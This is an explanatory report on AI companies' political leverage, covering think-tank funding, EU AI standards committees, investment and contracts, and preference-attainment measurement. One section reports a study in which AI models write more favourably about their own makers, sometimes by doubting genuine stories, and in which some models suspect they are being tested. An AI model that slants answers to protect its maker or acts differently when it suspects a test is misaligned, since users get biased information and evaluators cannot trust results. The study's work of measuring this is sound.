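In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who led a team studying monopolies at the think tank New America, published a statement praising the European Commission's €2.4 billion fine against Google. According to The New York Times, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased. She later told Lynn that his team had to leave. Google, Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999.

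Slaughter denied that Google was the reason and blamed Lynn's failure to work openly with colleagues. Google also denied any part in the decision. The order of events is consistent with donor pressure, which would not have required a threat from Schmidt, since Slaughter knew who the donors were. But a dispute over how Lynn worked with colleagues could have led to the same outcome.

Lynn's team continued to criticise Google as an independent organisation. New America no longer housed these critics, though no one had changed their mind. A study like *Hall of Mirrors* would miss such a case because it covers only the comments that nonprofits submit, and would not detect a decision to stay silent. New America is still on Google's 2025 list.

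### Philanthropy for AI safety

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the best-known funder of work on AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grantees include the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In 2023 Politico reported that critics accused this network of steering Congress to focus on extreme risks and licensing rules, which would favour leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

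Open Philanthropy has financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and went to work for Anthropic in 2025. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. He has reportedly moved that stake into a nonprofit vehicle, which would keep him from profiting personally but could leave more money for grants if Anthropic does well.

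Some of the research on capture is also connected to Open Philanthropy. Kevin Wei, the first author of the interview study, was a technology policy fellow at RAND, a research institute that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, according to Politico.

Defenders reply that grantees often oppose the companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a past grantee, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, which would end much of Anthropic's work. In 2024, the lobbying arm of another grantee, the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

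This record is hard to reconcile with the claim that the philanthropy works for the companies, as is the fact that Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk from 2015, six years before Anthropic existed. The funder and Anthropic's founders more likely agree because they came from the same circle and already shared its views. Anthropic may still benefit, because a fellow who sincerely believes in strict rules for advanced models may help to write a law that suits Anthropic better than its rivals. The fellow's advice therefore needs the same scrutiny as that of a fellow paid by Google.

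Disclosure is uneven on both sides. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants with dates and amounts, while Google discloses less. But Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that Public First Action, which wants AI companies to be more transparent, does not disclose its own donors. Innovation Council Action, on the other side, doesn't disclose its donors either.

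### Paying those who agree, or changing what they say

In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for affordable credit for poor and minority families. The next year both filed comments opposing a proposed mortgage rule, arguing that large down payments would keep people from buying homes. Greenlining would very likely have held this view without the grant, but the grant may have paid for the staff time to write its comment.

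The Coca-Cola Foundation's $1 million gift to a US association of children's dentists looks different. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the evidence as unclear.

Bertrand and colleagues' results could mean that companies fund nonprofits that already agree with them, or that the money changes nonprofits' positions. Even in the first case, the funding can mislead a regulator, who may take the nonprofit's comment as a sign of independent concern. Disclosing the grant would fix much of that problem, because the regulator could discount the comment. But if the money changed the nonprofit's position, disclosure wouldn't recover the advice it would otherwise have given.

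Separating selection from influence requires a record of what recipients said about the same question before and after the grant, and a comparison group that wanted the money and didn't get it. OpenAI's unsuccessful applicants are such a group. If the 14 winners already agreed with the company more than the strongest losing applicants did, that would suggest selection. If the two groups started with similar views and only the winners moved towards OpenAI's, the money probably changed what they said. The researcher should also count the subjects that winners stopped writing about, to catch cases like New America.

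Fourteen grants are too few for a reliable answer. Anthropic's $200 million fund should make many more, and the company could record applicants' published positions and its reviewers' scores from the start. For federal rules, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) already compiles 2,664 comments on AI from 40 government consultations. Matching those comments to grants would require the date and amount of each payment, which Google's list omits.

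## Who writes the technical standards and codes for AI?

AI laws often set general requirements, such as managing risks or using suitable data, and what counts as enough is defined in later documents. Standards committees, government agencies and the companies themselves write those documents, so those who must follow the rules often help draft them.

### From request to legal force

The main technical duties in the EU's AI Act fall on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. Companies can meet many of these duties by following a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the European Commission has requested and approved. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, and the European Commission, in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, describe the steps:

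1. The Commission sends a request to European standards organisations. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and amended the request in 2025. Both are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations.
2. Experts write a draft in a joint committee called JTC 21, which has five working groups. The national organisations appoint the experts.
3. An annex links the draft's requirements to specific articles of the Act. Commission staff check the AI drafts themselves, without the outside consultants they have used for other products.
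4. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment through the national organisation.
5. The national organisations vote on the final text.
6. The Commission assesses the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
7. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

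A company may ignore the standard, but it would have to defend its own method point by point. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law even though private organisations write them, according to the European Ombudsman's September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

The AI standards were late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) shortened the process. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, the organisations can skip the final vote, in which case they hold comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. Outsiders can still comment, but their comments might not change the first version that companies follow, so it is more important to know who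 is in the drafting group.

### Decisions that the law leaves open

The AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system to an "acceptable" level without defining that level. It also requires "appropriate" practices for finding bias in training data. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, argue that lawmakers have in effect handed such questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. Experts disagree about what bias is, so the committee writing the standard has to choose a definition or avoid the question. A company that lost an argument in the European Parliament can make it again in the committee, whose work far fewer people follow.

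In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and only requirements help a company gain the presumption of conformity. If drafters change a "shall" to a "should", a company can skip that step and still follow the standard. The Commission can refuse to approve a text that is too weak, but only if it notices the weakness. Outside assessors won't always catch it either, because companies certify their own compliance for most high-risk uses that earlier product safety laws do not cover (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*).

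### Who sits on JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's participants. For its January 2025 report *Bias baked in*, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory compiled a list of 143 names. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom other people's posts clearly described as members, along with a few from sources such as conference profiles.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
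|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies make up 55% of the sample. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership, and the Commission told it that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, the sample would be missing 57 of them. The share from companies and consultancies would then be 39% if none of the missing people worked for them, and 68% if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online. But consultants have more reason to mention it than civil servants do, because advertising a seat can win them clients.

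Some national committees publish their members, which gives firmer numbers. Corporate interests account for 56% of experts on the French AI committee, 50% on the British one and 58% on the Dutch one, according to Kroet in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. These committees decide each country's position before a European vote, and a multinational can join several of them through its local offices. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions at a meeting, and all turned out to have the same line manager.

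Most of the industry representatives don't work for frontier AI companies. The group identified four current Microsoft employees on JTC 21, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, together about 5% of the sample. It named nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. More than half of the corporate representatives were European, from industries including telecoms and medical devices. The 55% figure is therefore good evidence of a strong business presence, but provides little information about the companies that build the most capable models. Those companies have more at stake in a separate EU code of practice for general-purpose models.

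### How the Commission and the standards bodies replied

The European Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that most participants came from industry, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, citing a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025.

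The two statements may differ because the membership changed between them or because they classify consultants differently. If consultants count as independents, industry's share of Corporate Europe Observatory's own sample falls from 55% to 38%, and everyone else makes up 62%. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they represent, so outsiders can't tell which classification is right. They also can't check the questionnaire results, which are on a platform that requires a login.

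CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, and point to the task group's workshops, surveys and newsletters. Corporate Europe Observatory had also objected to a committee meeting held in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission replied that the host national organisation chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the next meeting.

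### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

The Commission replied that it did not hold the affiliations, and that the standards bodies' platform shows only which national organisation appointed each expert. It added that releasing working documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because those rules would shut out every company that makes AI systems. This is a good objection to banning conflicts of interest but a much weaker one to disclosing them, since a public list of employers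 and clients would not exclude anyone.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it meaningfully reviews their standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do it. Her decision concerns the Commission's conduct and does not address whether companies changed the content of any standard, so it neither supports nor refutes a claim of capture.

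### Is it expertise or cost?

There is a reasonable case for a large industry presence. Engineers who build AI systems know which tests work, and the companies that will use a standard can tell whether it is practical. Trade unions accept part of this argument. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *STAND Newsletter* (2025) describes it as "normal" that most responses to a consultation on EU standardisation came from business associations. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials at a JTC 21 meeting in November 2025 blamed the late standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise. This suggests that the committee needed more engineers, regardless of who employed them.

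Many people with relevant knowledge can't afford to take part. ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2024) reports that Belgian environmental, social and consumer groups asked their government to have the national standards organisation remove the barrier created by its membership fee. Experts also typically pay for their own travel, which is a much greater burden for a charity than for Microsoft. There are other obstacles too. HLF Workstream 3's *Annexes survey results* (2024), a survey for an EU forum on standardisation, found that 8 of 14 member states had no contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics participate. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to documents.

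The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small firms in standard-setting, but none of them has a vote. The Commission puts their average grants at a combined €4.2 million a year. The trade unions' share is €366,000. The grants have to cover standards of every kind, from toys to medical devices.

Where such groups have money, they do a good deal of technical work. Small Business Standards, one of the four, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. (Small Business Standards represents companies, so researchers who count it as civil society will understate industry's share.)

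Cost therefore explains at least part of the imbalance. Expertise explains some decisions better than others. An engineer may know best how to measure a hiring system's error rate, but has no special authority on how many good applicants the system should be allowed to reject. Two experts in the standards process, Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw, propose dividing the work roughly along these lines, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Standards organisations would handle compatibility between products and minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would handle cases where a provider's interests conflict with those of the people its product affects. The AI Act already allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", but in February 2026 it was not planning to.

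Even if cost and expertise fully explained why company staff are overrepresented on standards committees, those committees could still write standards that favour industry.

### Codes and committees elsewhere

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers transparency, copyright and the safety of the most advanced models. Independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, but only the model providers were to have dedicated workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory expected them to do most of the work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the final code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's refusal shows that the code was not what every company wanted, but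 the companies, including Meta, may still have weakened it during drafting.

ISO/IEC SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, has more influence in Europe than its formal role suggests. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards in JTC 21's programme were very similar to international ones. A vice-president from Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. Six of the seven international standards with a named editor had one from a company. The four organisations that the EU funds have no automatic right to attend SC 42's meetings.

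In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance. In February 2024 it launched an AI consortium with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as universities and civil society groups. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests companies' models by agreement and is the industry's main point of contact with the government. NIST's guidance can later gain legal weight. Texas's AI law, for example, gives a legal defence to companies that follow NIST's guidance on generative AI.

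The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Researchers should compare these standards with the safety policies the six companies already had in September. If the standards require nothing new, the companies will have made their own practices the national benchmark.

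| Forum | Who takes part | What is public | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | Company, academic and civil society experts; national organisations vote | Drafts at the enquiry stage; no participant list or minutes | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission approves |
| Code of practice | Independent chairs, model providers and other stakeholders | Successive drafts, chairs and signatories | A recognised way to show compliance |
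| SC 42 | Experts from national organisations worldwide | Some officers and editors; finished standards, mostly for sale | None, unless a government or the EU adopts the text |
| NIST | Companies, universities and civil society groups | Consortium members, draft guidance and many comments | Voluntary, with some weight in state law |
| White House accord | Six companies and the administration | Companies' names and deadlines | Voluntary |

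### From seats to adopted text

Seats on a standards committee are the easiest thing to count but the least informative measure of influence. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Chair and editor posts are more informative, because an editor handles the wording and the head of a working group judges when its members have reached consensus.

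The draft text that a company submits is better evidence still, because it shows what the company wanted. The most revealing evidence is how much of that text the committee adopted. Researchers need both the draft and the adopted text to measure this, since the adopted text alone doesn't show who proposed it. This evidence is also the hardest to get, because CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents to outsiders.

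Counting a company's committee seats and posts can overstate its influence, as a dispute over quality management shows. According to an expert on both committees, large US technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard for SC 42 and was also the editor for this item in JTC 21. But ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk mainly as a risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for this part of the Act, and JTC 21 drafted a separate European one.

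The companies may not have lost completely. JTC 21 agreed to follow the international text line by line wherever it could, and the argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Delay helps companies that don't want the rules, especially since the Commission later proposed to postpone the high-risk rules until the standards were ready. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of causing such delays on purpose, whereas Commission officials blamed the lack of expertise. The committee's minutes might help show who is right, but only participants and a few officials can read them.

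## What political leverage do AI companies have besides what they spend?

Governments rely on AI companies for investment, software and technical knowledge, and many people now ask the companies' products about politics. Each of these gives the companies leverage that lobbying reports and election filings do not record.

### Why officials may give way before anyone asks

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that business is more than one interest group among many. Voters expect governments to deliver jobs and growth, but in a market economy managers decide where to build, which technology to use and how many people to employ. Lindblom called this the "privileged position of business" (Blokland, *Politics is no Match for Business*).

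In a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison", Lindblom added that many reforms trigger automatic punishment. If a new rule makes investment less profitable, companies invest less and the economy slows. Companies don't need to coordinate for this to happen, because each is only protecting its own profits. Politicians who foresee this abandon the reform. Farrelly (2007) writes in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* that the market "represses" change without stopping it completely.

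The ability to postpone investment can give companies a lot of leverage even when they spend little on lobbying. The investment firm Apollo expected the largest cloud companies to make about $646 billion of capital investments in 2026, or roughly 2% of US GDP, according to Fortune (2026). Postponing 1% of that would withhold about $6.5 billion. Eleven technology companies and their associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of the year. At that rate, $6.5 billion would cover more than 75 years of their lobbying.

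This kind of power varies with how easily a company can leave a country, and limits on political donations would not reduce it. Good Authority, a political science site, describes research by Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke on the bank rescues of 2008. US banks depended on the US market, so the Treasury secretary could threaten Wells Fargo, a healthy bank, with trouble from its regulator if it refused state capital. HSBC, which had large deposits abroad, turned down capital from the British government.

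### Business does best when few people are watching

Writing on the rules for company takeovers, Culpepper concluded in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience is how much an issue matters to the average voter. On issues that few voters follow, managers know more than legislators, who tend to defer to them. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) identifies this deference and skilled lobbying, rather than campaign donations, as the main sources of managers' influence.

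The midterms showed that AI as a whole is no longer a quiet issue. But few voters will read a procurement clause or the definition of a frontier model, and if Culpepper is right, companies will get their way most often on such details. A researcher could test this by checking whether companies get their way more often on provisions the press ignored than on provisions of the same law that it covered.

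Lindblom's and Culpepper's arguments also partly conflict. Voters notice a recession, so the threat of lost investment can work even on an issue that gets a lot of public attention. The threat would be most effective against a proposal that would stop construction, such as a ban on large training runs. A requirement to publish safety plans costs too little to be a believable reason for cancelling a data centre.

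### AI investment as a share of growth

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The government raised its figure from a first estimate of 3.4%, partly because of stronger investment in AI and software (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). In that first estimate, investment rose by 37.4% in information processing equipment and by 9.6% in software (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

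The national accounts have no line for AI, so analysts have to choose which categories to count. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, shows how much the choice matters. All three figures are shares of US growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026:

| What counts as AI investment | Share of growth |
|---|---|
| All information processing equipment, software and data centres | 50% |
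| Computers, related equipment and software | 44% |
| The same, minus net imports of computers and chips | 36% |

Knightley prefers the last version and rounds it down to about a third, because some of the spending is unrelated to AI. Subtracting imports is the right choice for measuring leverage, because if a company cancels an order for servers made in Taiwan, most of the lost production is in Taiwan.

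Staff at the Federal Reserve have published a method that anyone can repeat each quarter. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade. Leaving out a small correction for compounding, each contribution is:

category's share of GDP in the previous quarter × its real growth in the quarter × 4

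A category that makes up 1% of GDP and grows 8% in a quarter adds about 0.32 percentage points to the annualized GDP growth rate (1% × 8% × 4). Soto and colleagues warn that their categories include ordinary office computers and electrical infrastructure for factories unrelated to AI.

AI's contribution to economic growth is better measured in percentage points than as a share, because growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. Growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. If AI had added 0.8 points both then and in the third quarter of 2026, its share would have fallen from 400% to 19%, though the economy's reliance on AI had hardly changed. An estimate for the first three quarters of 2025, also reported by Fortune, put AI's contribution at 0.3 points out of 2.5, or 12%. That is far below ING's later figures, probably in part because the methods differ.

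These sums describe where growth came from, and the economy might lose more or less than that if the investment stopped. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that data centres have squeezed out home building, some of which could then return. But Knightley estimates that gains in share prices since ChatGPT's release have raised consumer spending by about $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. A law that frightened investors could put some of that spending at risk before any company changed its building plans.

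The figures also cover the whole sector. Most of the investment comes from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, so a government could punish a single AI developer without losing much of that investment.

### Contracts, and how hard it would be to switch

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. That ceiling is only 3% of OpenAI's $6.7 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026, so the company could afford to lose the contract. The ceiling also overstates what the government has spent, since the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million when it first announced OpenAI's award.

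Contract values can understate dependence too. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1. An agency that accepted and rebuilt its work around one model would barely appear in the spending records, but would find it hard to refuse a higher price later. Agencies also buy models through cloud providers and other contractors, and the main contract record then names the reseller.

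A better measure would count the tasks that an agency could not move to another supplier. Suppose an agency uses AI for 20 tasks, 15 of which rely on one company's model, and its staff have tested a replacement for 12 of the 15. The company's share of the tasks is 75%, but only three tasks, or 15%, would stop if it withdrew. Civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which could supply the data for the company's share. To measure how many tasks would stop, agencies would have to test replacements and report the results. The Pentagon, where dependence may matter most, does not have to publish an inventory, so outsiders know less about its AI use than about that of civilian agencies.

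### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes structural power as a relationship in which companies and the state depend on each other. In its example, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary courted German car makers while imposing punishing taxes on foreign banks. Both industries were large, but the government's plan for growth relied on car makers.

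Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can also keep other contractors from using Anthropic's products in their defence work.

Courts have since disagreed about the government's powers. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

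The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A developer's continuing control over its product is one source of its leverage over customers, but in this case that control became the legal ground for punishing the developer.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, as HSBC refused state capital, but it could not escape US jurisdiction. The Pentagon also had contracts with three other developers on similar terms. The case is therefore good evidence that the state can seriously harm one supplier when the state has alternatives, but weak evidence about what would happen if all four refused the same condition. The other three have now seen the harm that refusing can bring, which probably makes a joint refusal less likely.

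### Information that only the companies hold

A central part of Culpepper's account is that managers know more than policymakers, according to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of his book. In AI the gap is unusually wide. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that without better reporting, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, but the point about reporting also applies to much milder regulation. If officials can't check a company's claim that a rule is unworkable, they have to accept the claim or risk imposing a rule that doesn't work.

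One way to track this gap is to list facts that a regulator would need, such as the abilities of unreleased models, recent safety incidents and the number of chips a company controls. A researcher would then score how the government learns each one:

- 0 if it doesn't learn the fact at all
- 1 if the company volunteers it
- 2 if the law requires the company to report it
- 3 if officials can check it themselves

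A rising score would mean the companies' advantage was shrinking. But the score depends on which facts are on the list, and outsiders may leave off the most important ones because they don't know about them.

Barnett also rates how easily governments could reverse several obstacles to restraining AI. He considers the companies' political influence reversible, but society's dependence on AI hard to reverse. If he is right, researchers should track procurement and everyday use more closely than lobbying.

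### Do AI systems protect their makers?

Millions of people ask chatbots about politics, and the companies that make those chatbots have political interests of their own. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (September 2026) tested whether AI models play down their makers' controversies.

Finke and Casper chose 21 models, three each from seven companies, and 206 negative news stories about those companies. Most of the stories came from the New York Times and Hacker News, a technology forum, between April 2024 and April 2026. The researchers gave the models the stories with 25 prompts, including requests for a summary and questions about whether the author was fair or whether to boycott the company. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was, without being told who had made the model they were judging. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods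 before running the test.

The analysis adjusts for the seriousness of each company's scandals and for how favourably each model writes about everyone, because differences in either would make a simple average misleading. It then tests, for example, whether xAI's Grok models write more favourably about xAI than their general tone and the seriousness of the stories would predict. A result of 1 would mean total favouritism and 0 none. The last column gives the result in points on the five-point scale.

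| Company | Favouritism | 95% confidence interval | Points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's effects are too small for a user to notice in a single conversation. But every copy of a model has the same slant, so it doesn't cancel out across copies the way the biases of individual journalists partly do.

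Anthropic's models sometimes showed the slant by doubting that a story was genuine. A keyword search suggested that they did so in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. Some stories were newer than the models' training data, but adjusting for this barely changed the main results. Two Claude models also sometimes warned users that Anthropic had made them, which no other model did.

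Finke and Casper can't say what caused the favouritism. A company may have trained for it, it may be a side effect of something else, such as training on employees' writing, or a model may have developed it without either. In its published guidance for Claude, Anthropic asks for even-handedness on political topics, but also for caution about actions that could harm Anthropic's reputation. A charge of capture requires intent, so the cause matters there, but the slant could help the company regardless of its cause.

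The newest model from each of the four companies showed the least favouritism or tied for the least. That may be real progress, or newer models may be better at detecting tests. At least 23 answers from Claude models included a suspicion that the question was a test. The study also had few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba, and it used the companies' developer interfaces, where models may behave differently than in the consumer apps.

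The main limitation for studying political influence is that only two of the 25 prompts were about regulation. Nobody measured whether the answers changed a reader's opinion, either. A more direct test would be to ask each model about bills its maker had publicly supported or opposed, and compare its answers with those of rival models.

### What can be tracked every quarter

| Source of leverage | Measure | How often | What remains a judgement |
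|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Percentage points of growth, after imports | Quarterly | Which categories count as AI |
| Government contracts | Money committed to each supplier | Quarterly | Whether an agency could switch |
| Private information | Score for how officials learn key facts | Yearly | Which facts belong on the list |
| AI systems | Favouritism towards the maker | Quarterly, if someone repeats the test | Whether it changes opinions or votes |

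It is better to wait for revised growth figures, since the government publishes three estimates for each quarter and the second one for the third quarter of 2026 was almost a percentage point higher than the first. Developers could train models to do well on the favouritism test, because Finke and Casper have published their prompts and many of their stories. Anyone repeating the test should keep some stories unpublished and add new ones each quarter, while retaining enough old ones to make the results comparable.

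## How often do AI companies get the policies they ask for?

Across 12 government decisions on AI between 2023 and 2026, frontier AI companies and their main suppliers got what they asked for about a third of the time. They got part of it slightly more often and lost in the remaining cases. This match between request and result, called preference attainment, is easier to measure than influence because company statements and final laws are both public. But a company can get what it asked for without having influenced the decision.

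### Measuring the distance

Calculating preference attainment requires placing three positions on one scale from 0 to 100. For an AI safety bill, 0 could mean no new duties for developers, and 100 could mean the strictest version anyone proposed.

- R is what the company requested.
- O is the outcome.
- E is the outcome to expect if the company had not lobbied.

The company's gain is then:

gain = |R − E| − |R − O|

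The vertical bars mean the distance between two positions. Take an invented example in which a company asks for 20, the legislature would have passed a law at 70 without its lobbying, and the final law is at 50:

|20 − 70| − |20 − 50| = 50 − 30 = 20

The law ended up 20 points closer to the company's request than it otherwise would have. A negative result would mean the law had moved away from the request.

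Nobody can observe E, so researchers often replace it with what would happen if no law passed. In this example, that is 0:

|20 − 0| − |20 − 50| = 20 − 30 = −10

The company has now lost 10 points instead of gaining 20, although the law and the request are the same. Only the first calculation measures influence, because it compares the outcome with what would have happened if the company had stayed quiet.

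### Luck, allies and inflated demands

If a budget shortage would have weakened the same invented law to 50 anyway, then E is 50 and the company's gain is zero. Someone who looked only at the request and the final law could not tell this case from the first.

A different error arises when several companies ask for the same policy. If five companies all asked for 20 and the law moved by 20, each would score a gain of 20. Their scores would add up to 100 points of influence, and would not show which company, if any, had moved the law.

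Companies can also ask for more than they want. If the company really wanted 50 and asked for 20 as a bargaining position, it appears to have won 40% of the change it sought:

(70 − 50) ÷ (70 − 20) = 40%

Comparing a company's stated requests with the final policy can understate its success. A company that asks for more than it wants may appear to have won only part of its request when it got everything it wanted. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) warns that even interviews tend to reveal strategic positions instead of real preferences. The comparison can also overstate success, because a company that endorses a bill shortly before a governor signs it is counted as getting what it asked for.

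A company's preferences can also change. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Congress has passed no licensing law, which counts as a win for OpenAI only if it is measured against his later position.

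Dür adds that a group may achieve a lot just by preventing a worse outcome. If rivals would have pushed the invented law to 90 without the company's opposition, E is 90 and the gain is 40. Egerod and Junk have estimated how opponents' lobbying affects a group's success. AI policy needs similar estimates, because AI companies often lobby against one another.

The main alternatives to preference attainment are tracing how a decision came about and asking participants who they think had influence. Dür argues that tracing tends to understate influence, because private lobbying leaves gaps in the evidence, while preference attainment tends to overstate it. He recommends combining methods. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) did so for Swiss energy policy. It used a survey of 312 stakeholders to compare groups' preference attainment with how influential they considered themselves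 and how influential others considered them.

A company may also get its way without lobbying. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) surveyed interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted, even when they lobbied little. This could reflect the leverage Lindblom described, though the finding relies on the leaders' own judgement of their success.

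### How business can be closer and still lose

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) made the most detailed measurement of this kind in *Interest group success in the European Union*. They asked European Commission officials to place interest groups, EU institutions and final laws on scales from 0 to 100. The data cover 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010, 112 disputed issues and 1,043 positions, 651 of them held by businesses.

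One issue was tyre noise. Tyre and car makers wanted no tighter limits (0), which is also what would have happened without a law. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100). An official judged the final law to be at about 75 on this scale, so the manufacturers scored −75 and the environmental groups 75.

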